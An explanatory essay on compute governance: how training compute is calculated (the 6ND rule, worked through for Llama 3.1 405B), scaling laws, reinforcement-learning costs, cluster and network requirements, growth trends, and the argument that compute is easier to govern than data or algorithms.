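# Compute governance: why training AI takes so much computing power, and proposals for a body to track it

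## How training turns data into computation

Compute governance is the attempt to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence through the computing power it runs on. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, subsidise chip production and help pay for access to large machines. More ambitious proposals would require companies to report how much computing power they hold and what they do with it, and would have a public body collect and check the reports. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a general case for such measures. It identifies three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", and argues that compute is the input through which policymakers can best influence AI.

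Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Anyone who knows the size of the model and the quantity of training data can work out the amount on paper, to a good approximation.

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that manufacturers design for this kind of calculation and sell to data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the chip most comparisons use. A cluster is many AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task.

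Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example. Newer models have long overtaken it, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports its size, the amount of training data, the number of chips and the speed at which they ran. Few companies publish these figures for their best models. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, its report on a partial disclosure by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

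### One training step

Training repeats one cycle, called a training step, very many times. For most of the Llama run, each step began with a batch of about 16 million tokens, arranged as 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each.

In the forward pass, the cluster runs the batch through the model. Each token becomes a list of 16,384 numbers, and 126 layers transform that list one after another, mostly by multiplying it by tables of parameters and adding up the products. For each position in the text, the model then outputs a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

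The correct answer is the token that came next in the original text, so developers can train on trillions of tokens without people labelling them. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The software averages the loss over the batch.

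Next, in the backward pass, the chips work back from the loss through the layers and calculate, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger. These 405 billion values make up the gradient. The step ends with the update, in which an optimisation rule moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The chips then run the next batch through the updated model. Meta's published batch sizes imply a little over a million such steps.

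No single chip could do this, because the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The Llama Team spread the model over 128 chips and ran 128 such groups side by side, for a total of 16,384 chips. Each group processed 16 of the 2,048 sequences, and the groups combined their results after every step. The chips therefore have to keep pace with one another, and the failure of one can force the whole job to restart. During one 54-day period, the team recorded 466 interruptions, most of them caused by faulty hardware.

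### Counting the operations

Calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. One of the tables in Llama 3.1 405B, for example, turns a list of 16,384 numbers into a list of 53,248, so it has 16,384 × 53,248 parameters, or about 872 million. To process one token, a chip multiplies each of these parameters by one of the incoming numbers and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 1.7 billion FLOP for this table. Nearly all of the model's parameters are in tables like this, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

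The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer needs two calculations in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass. The first finds how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters. The second finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs to continue the backward pass. Each is about as large as the layer's forward calculation, so across all layers they come to 4N FLOP per token. Updating the parameters adds very little, since it takes a handful of operations per parameter at each step, while the forward and backward passes over a batch of 16 million tokens take about 100 million per parameter.

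Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the rule in this form, which is still the standard one, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the rule to a list of open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7×10^24 FLOP. That is less than a twentieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as much text. If a developer trains on the same data several times, D includes the tokens from every pass.

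The measured amount of computation depends on what counts as one operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts two, as manufacturers do when they state the speed of their chips. A reporting rule that didn't specify which method to use would allow counts of the same computation to differ by a factor of two.

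### Where the rule is only approximate

The rule leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other. The part of the model called attention does this by processing each token using the tokens before it, and the work grows with the length of the context, which is the text the model takes in at once. Kaplan and colleagues put the extra computation for a forward pass at 2 × layers × context length × width FLOP per token, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. They then dropped the term because it was small in the models they studied.

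For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the same formula adds about 4% to 6ND at a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67% at the model's full context of 131,072 tokens. Because of this extra computation, the Llama Team kept long sequences for the last part of pretraining, about 800 billion tokens, so 6ND is still a good estimate for the whole run. NVIDIA's instructions for benchmarking the same model use 2.17×10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above 6ND. The difference between 4% and 9% is probably due to whether one counts every pair of tokens in a sequence or only the pairs in which one token can draw on the other.

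A larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain alternative blocks, called "experts", and the model sends each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token. N must therefore count only the active parameters, those that each token passes through. Both ÜberWeb and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, use this definition. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Someone who used the advertised total as N would overestimate the model's training compute twentyfold.

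Researchers also differ over which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, whereas the Chinchilla study of 2022 included them. The choice matters for small models, but in Llama 3.1 405B the table makes up only about half a percent of all parameters.

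### From operations to days: Llama 3.1 405B

With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure that the Llama Team reports. To turn it into time one needs a speed, and the unit for speed is FLOP/s, operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, not least because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. FLOP describes a finished quantity of work, like the kilometres of a journey, and says nothing about how long the work took. FLOP/s describes what a chip or a cluster can do. A small cluster can reach the same total as a large one if it runs for longer.

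According to NVIDIA, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a number format that takes up 16 bits, and twice that in an 8-bit format. Speeds are therefore comparable only within one format. Real training runs also stay far below the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. Meta's chips managed about 400 trillion FLOP/s each in the main configuration, roughly 40% of the peak, so the cluster as a whole ran at

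16,384 × (400×10^12) ≈ 6.6×10^18 FLOP/s.

At that speed, one training step takes about six seconds, and 3.8×10^25 FLOP take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. This is about 26 million H100-hours, or 3,000 years on a single H100 with enough memory.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers every size in the family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, 17% more than the calculated 26.3 million. That would be 78 days on 16,384 chips. Interruptions and attention work probably explain much of the gap. The Llama Team reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so interruptions may have taken up to a tenth, which would raise the calculated figure to about 29 million. The attention work that 6ND leaves out adds about 4%, bringing it to about 30.5 million. Meta does not itemise its total, and the close match may be partly luck, but nothing in the total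 suggests that the 6ND rule is badly wrong.

An outside body may find it more useful to run the calculation in reverse, estimating operations from chip-hours. An inspector might know only the chip-hours, from a cloud company's bills for instance, and have to guess how efficiently the chips ran. Multiplying 30.84 million hours by the H100's peak speed and by a utilisation of 30–50% gives between 3.3×10^25 and 5.5×10^25 FLOP, a wide range that includes the true figure. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since estimates from hardware usually depend on an assumed utilisation. Even the entries it marks as "confident" in its database have a margin of error of a factor of three either way.

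### Inference

Inference means running a model after training, whether for customers or inside the company. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training uses. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 810 billion FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4×10^14 FLOP. An H100 could do that in one second at the speed it reached in training, but generating text is slower in practice.

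Producing one answer takes far less compute than training a model, but a popular product produces a great many answers. Training takes 6ND operations and running the model takes 2N per token, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 47 trillion tokens.

Training and inference also divide work among chips differently. A training run is one job, and thousands of chips have to finish each step together. Inference splits into separate requests, which many independent copies of the model can answer in different places. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fits in the memory of two ordinary servers with eight H100s each. For models of 2024, these differences mostly made training and inference easy to tell apart.

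### Reinforcement learning

Predicting the next token of existing text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. What follows is post-training, and reinforcement learning (RL) has become a costly part of it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 paper; he is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

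In RL the model produces much of its own training data. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides an RL step into three phases. First, the model writes answers, known as rollouts, to a batch of prompts, typically about 8,000 for a model with 32 billion parameters. Next, the answers are scored. A program may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a second model may judge answers to less clear-cut tasks. Finally, a backward pass adjusts the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more probable. The adjusted model then answers the next batch of prompts.

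*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the FLOPs for GRPO, a common RL method in which the model answers each prompt several times and learns from how the answers compare. Generating a token takes 2N FLOPs. Evaluating it with a reference model, normally a frozen earlier copy that keeps the new one from drifting too far, takes another 2N, and learning from it takes the usual 6N. The total is 10N per generated token, compared with 6N per token in pretraining. By this count, RL on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would exceed its pretraining compute after about 9.4 trillion generated tokens.

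Counting operations probably understates the burden of generating answers. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process all of its tokens at once. A model that writes an answer has to produce one token before it can begin the next, and *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) gives this as the reason generation is particularly resource-intensive. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every update changes the model, so the developer has to keep generating new answers, whereas pretraining can keep using a fixed stock of text.

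Reinforcement learning (RL) blurs the line between training and inference. A model does the same calculation, at 2N operations per token, whether it is writing rollouts or answering customers, and only the later use of the text differs. Counting all inference as customer service would therefore miss a good part of the training. Reporting only total compute also hides the split between training and inference. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides RL compute into generation, learning and feedback, and recommends that research papers report this breakdown along with the total.

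The benefit of a FLOP of RL is less settled than its cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks in which one attempt takes more than a million tokens and is graded only as a pass or fail. The model then learns less than one bit of information from a million tokens of work. By the paper's estimate, RL on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But the amount of information is a poor measure of its usefulness, since it may concern exactly the skill that the developer wants. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan uses the three models to show what RL can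 add when pretraining performance does not improve. Because the index is Anthropic's own and its test settings varied between models, the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

Spending on reinforcement learning (RL) has grown quickly. In June 2025 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis still described it as generally small compared with spending on pretraining. Less than a year later, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cited a disclosure by Cursor, maker of a programming tool, that RL for its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, finds in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the frontier is now moving out of reach for most researchers, as pretraining was at the beginning of 2023.

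Not every leading model takes far more computation to train than Llama 3.1 405B. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the other lead author on the 2020 paper, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, or under about 2.6 times the figure for Llama. He has since clarified that this includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply to the post suggests that the company's largest models are exceptions.

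## Why large models need so much compute

The 6ND rule gives the compute needed for a training run once a developer has chosen a model size and an amount of data. Developers keep choosing larger models because of scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models and measuring how the loss falls as parameters, data and compute increase. The loss falls slowly, but steadily enough that a company can forecast roughly what a larger run will achieve before paying for it.

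### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of a model turned out to matter little. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size mattered much more. When data and training time were not holding the model back, the loss followed a power law,

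L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for data was 0.095, and the exponent for compute, when the developer divides it well between size and data, was 0.050.

With an exponent of 0.050, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again, and halving it would take about a million times the original amount. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

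The same experiments found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and increase the data less than twofold. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

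### Chinchilla and its formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the large language models of the time were far too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little data. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. The best model size grew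 with compute (C) as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Part of the disagreement with the 2020 result comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the small late updates help reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss measured early in a run was higher than it would have been at the end of a short run with its own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this biased the results towards larger models. They also used larger models in their own experiments, most of them above 500 million parameters.

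To test the new advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8×10^23 FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The team also changed the optimisation rule and made small changes to the tokeniser, so the improvement may not be due only to the different balance of parameters and data. They also had only this one pair of runs at that scale.

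Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

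The first published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
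| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the 20 used for Chinchilla itself. The new constants give about 20. The original result was off partly because the value of β was rounded to 0.28 in print, and partly because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. One of the original lead authors confirmed the fitting error. That error also made the original confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new constants are still imprecise, especially B, but all three methods now agree on the recommended ratio.

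The corrected formula shows where the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla comes from. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13, which with E makes a total of 2.00. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, for a total of 1.97. This difference of less than 0.03 accompanied a gap of almost 8 percentage points on MMLU, which helps to explain why developers pay so much for small reductions in loss. If a developer gave Chinchilla ten times the compute, again divided equally between size and data, the two avoidable terms would shrink by about a third.

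*Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to Chinchilla's formula that is usually more accurate at predicting runs outside the fitted data. On one large collection of runs, it cut the error for models larger than those in the fit by about two-thirds, but it did barely better than Chinchilla's formula on the most distant extrapolations. Forecasts far beyond past runs therefore call for caution, whichever formula is used.

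### Ten times the size, a hundred times the compute

If D is 20 times N, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Compute then grows with the square of model size, because a larger model needs more operations per token and more tokens. The table gives Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for several model sizes. The last column adds how long a single H100 would take if it had enough memory and ran at 400 trillion FLOP/s, the speed Meta's chips reached in the Llama run.

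| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2×10^20 | 3.5 days |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2×10^22 | 1 year |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9×10^24 | 300 years |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3×10^26 | 10,000 years |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3×10^28 | 1 million years |

The lower rows extrapolate a long way, since Chinchilla, the largest run in the study, took less than 10^24 FLOP.

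Few developers now keep to 20 training tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists 39 for Llama 3.1 405B, 214 for Llama 3 70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. The mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have ratios of 400 and 484, counting only active parameters. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio has risen by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

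*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with every parameter. Llama 3 70B took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 230 billion parameters. By the corrected formula, its loss would have been only about 0.01 lower, while each token it generated would have taken more than three times as much compute. (The formula's constants come from smaller models trained on other text, so this is a rough comparison.) A company that expects many users will usually prefer the smaller model. The quality of the data can also shift the best ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others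 which found that fewer tokens per parameter are enough when the text is better.

Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. But that ratio varies between models, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Chinchilla and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Llama took more than ten times the compute to train.

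### Why one chip is not enough

Running a model requires memory for its parameters, and training it requires several times more. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual accounting for Adam, a common optimisation rule. Each parameter takes up 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The chips also keep a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter, because the updates are often too small to register in the 2-byte version. Another 8 bytes hold two running averages of past gradients, which Adam uses to decide how far to move the parameter. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass.

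Training even a small model can take more memory than a single chip has. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing memory use in training, reports that the parameters of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 fill only 3 gigabytes, yet developers couldn't train the model on a chip with 32 gigabytes using the standard software of the time.

At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 81 H100s can hold. The more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Activating only a small share of the parameters reduces the computation, but it doesn't reduce memory in the same way, because different tokens pass through different experts and the cluster has to hold them all. By the same estimate, the model would need 25.6 terabytes, or 320 H100s, though DeepSeek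 may have needed less if it used more compact number formats. Newer chips have more memory than the H100, but a chip with 300 gigabytes would still hold little more than 1% of the total.

A developer willing to wait could in principle keep most of this on disks and load it piece by piece, but time is the harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 years on one chip. Even an H100 that always ran at its theoretical peak in an 8-bit format would need about 8,000 years to perform the estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. To finish within months, a developer has to divide the work among tens of thousands of chips or more.

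### Why the chips need a fast network

When training is divided among many chips, they have to combine their gradients at every step. With a common method, each of n groups of chips sends and receives 2 × (n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes. Each of the 128 groups in the Llama run has to send and receive about 1.6 terabytes, or 12.6 gigabytes per chip, about every six seconds. The communication demands within a group are even greater, because chips that share a layer have to exchange intermediate results many times during each step.

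This is harder when a developer splits the same run between two distant sites. Each site can add up its own gradients first, but it must then send the 810-gigabyte sum to the other. Doing so within six seconds would require a connection that carries more than a terabit per second in each direction. Over an ordinary link of 5 gigabits per second, each exchange would take about 22 minutes, and the million or so steps of the run would take more than 40 years.

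Large companies can lay or lease enough fibre to avoid the problem, at least between a few sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Sites can instead communicate less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps before the sites average their changes. Averaging every 500 steps in the Llama example would mean one 22-minute exchange for every 50 minutes of training, which even the ordinary link could handle. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned.

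Results so far are encouraging but come from fairly small models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later version, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model scored as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. The failure of one site delayed the shared update but did not stop the run. The model's gradient is only 24 gigabytes, about a thirty-fourth of Llama's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for the largest models.

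DiLoCo also leaves much of the need for clusters in place. Each site still has to hold a full copy of the model and its training state, which for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes hundreds of chips with a fast network between them. But a developer can spread one run over several smaller sites instead of using one very large one, so anyone who tries to find large training runs by looking for large buildings could miss it.

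### How fast training runs have grown

Developers have acted on the scaling laws by greatly increasing the compute they use for training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of roughly 10,000 times.

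Most of this growth comes from spending more money. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth, although Epoch AI estimated them over different periods. Such growth will be hard to sustain because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs that keep growing fivefold a year must eventually take up an ever larger share of the world's chips.

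Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 large models released after 2020, that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer runs. The growth rates suggest a smaller share, since a 1.4-fold annual increase in training time accounts for only about a fifth of a fivefold annual increase in compute on a logarithmic scale.

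There is an economic limit to how long a training run should last. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a run that takes too long will end up behind one that began after it. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same price, a combined gain of about 4.05-fold. If a run has to finish on a given date, each extra year of training means starting with methods and chips that are 4.05 times less effective. Useful computation in a run of t years is therefore proportional to t × 4.05^−t, which is greatest when t = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. With the newer figure of 1.49 for hardware, the limit would be about 8 months.

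The estimate is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at between twofold and sixfold a year. Its 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the central estimates, the longest runs will reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters faster or by spreading runs over more clusters.

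The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million. The compute estimate is very uncertain because it depends on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI labels it "Speculative", which its *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate within a factor of 30 in either direction. The true value is probably not near the bottom of that range, because Epoch AI has a firmer estimate of 4.6×10^26 FLOP for the previous model, Grok 3, and Grok 4 is unlikely to have taken much less.

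If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. No public estimate in Epoch AI's data is close to that, possibly because developers keep their figures secret. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. The trend is therefore based mainly on models released before 2026.

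The best models also no longer always come from the largest training runs. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so effective that, by a rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and applied these methods to a smaller model, since doing so at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew much faster. The low figures for most of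 the Claude models of 2026 fit this pattern.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total when post-training is 1% of it, but nearly triples the total once post-training makes up most of it.

The machines for much larger runs already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed per chip that Meta reached, the site could repeat the whole Grok 4 run in about ten days, and nine months of training would use about 1.4×10^28 FLOP. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a May 2026 filing that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the same filing, Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, so the site's total capacity is only an upper limit on what any one run there could use.

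## Why compute may be easier to govern than data or algorithms

If training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, a government that wants to influence AI can start with the chips. Sastry and colleagues develop this idea roughly as follows.

1. The most capable models need large amounts of compute.
2. Compute is detectable (outsiders can find it), excludable (its owner can deny people the use of it) and quantifiable (people can measure it).
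3. A handful of companies dominate the main steps in making AI chips.
4. Governments can therefore use compute to see, steer or restrict the development of AI.

Data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs, are information. Once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that can do only so much work at a time. Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to rate all three inputs on the four properties, along with skilled people and the finished model for comparison.

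| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

### Does capability depend on compute?

Developers have kept paying for larger training runs, which Sastry and colleagues take as evidence that compute reliably improves models. In recent accounts, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

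Small models can be exceptions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Someone could build a dangerous model for a narrow task with a similar amount of compute, and rules strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless projects. Sastry and colleagues accept this and conclude that compute governance best suits risks from a small number of very compute-intensive general models.

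Better algorithms and cheaper chips also reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability. This matters less if a government worries about whoever has the best model, because it can keep watching the largest users of compute for as long as more compute produces better models. But if it worries about a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, more and more people will be able to afford that ability, until watching the largest users no longer helps much.

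Some leading models, including GPT-5 and most of the Claude models of 2026, did not come from the largest training runs. But their developers also need chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A company's total compute is therefore probably a more dependable indicator of capability than the compute used in any single training run.

### Can outsiders find it?

A large AI cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking. Such a site needs permits, a power connection and a lot of cooling equipment.

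Data centres, unlike algorithms, can be seen from the air, and outside researchers already use satellite images to help estimate their computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The estimate also draws on a model of the cooling equipment's power use, company disclosures and what is known about the chips. If the site ran as efficiently as the Meta cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, it could repeat that training run in about two weeks.

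A determined owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, or spread a training run over several smaller sites. Most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so finding a building does not show that it holds AI chips, let alone what they are being used for. A government can learn from satellite images how much computing is possible at a site, but it needs the owner's cooperation to learn more.

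### Can anyone be kept from using it?

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the owner notices. Governments have much less success restricting ideas such as algorithms. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Data is somewhere in between, since a company can keep a private collection secret but cannot take back one it has published.

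The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it, which makes compute harder to govern. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference. A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country, and Sastry and colleagues include both cloud access and smuggling among the ways around American export controls.

When a customer rents computing power instead of buying chips, the provider can refuse to serve them. The provider usually charges by the chip-hour, so it already knows how much each customer uses. Regulators could also require it to check who its customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme the American government cannot know how China is using compute.

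This works only if the provider's own government cooperates. Customers who dislike the checks can look for a provider in a country that does not require them, a problem that Sastry and colleagues leave open for research. A chip's owner can stop almost anyone from using it, but a foreign government has to act through the owner or the owner's chip suppliers.

### Can anyone measure it?

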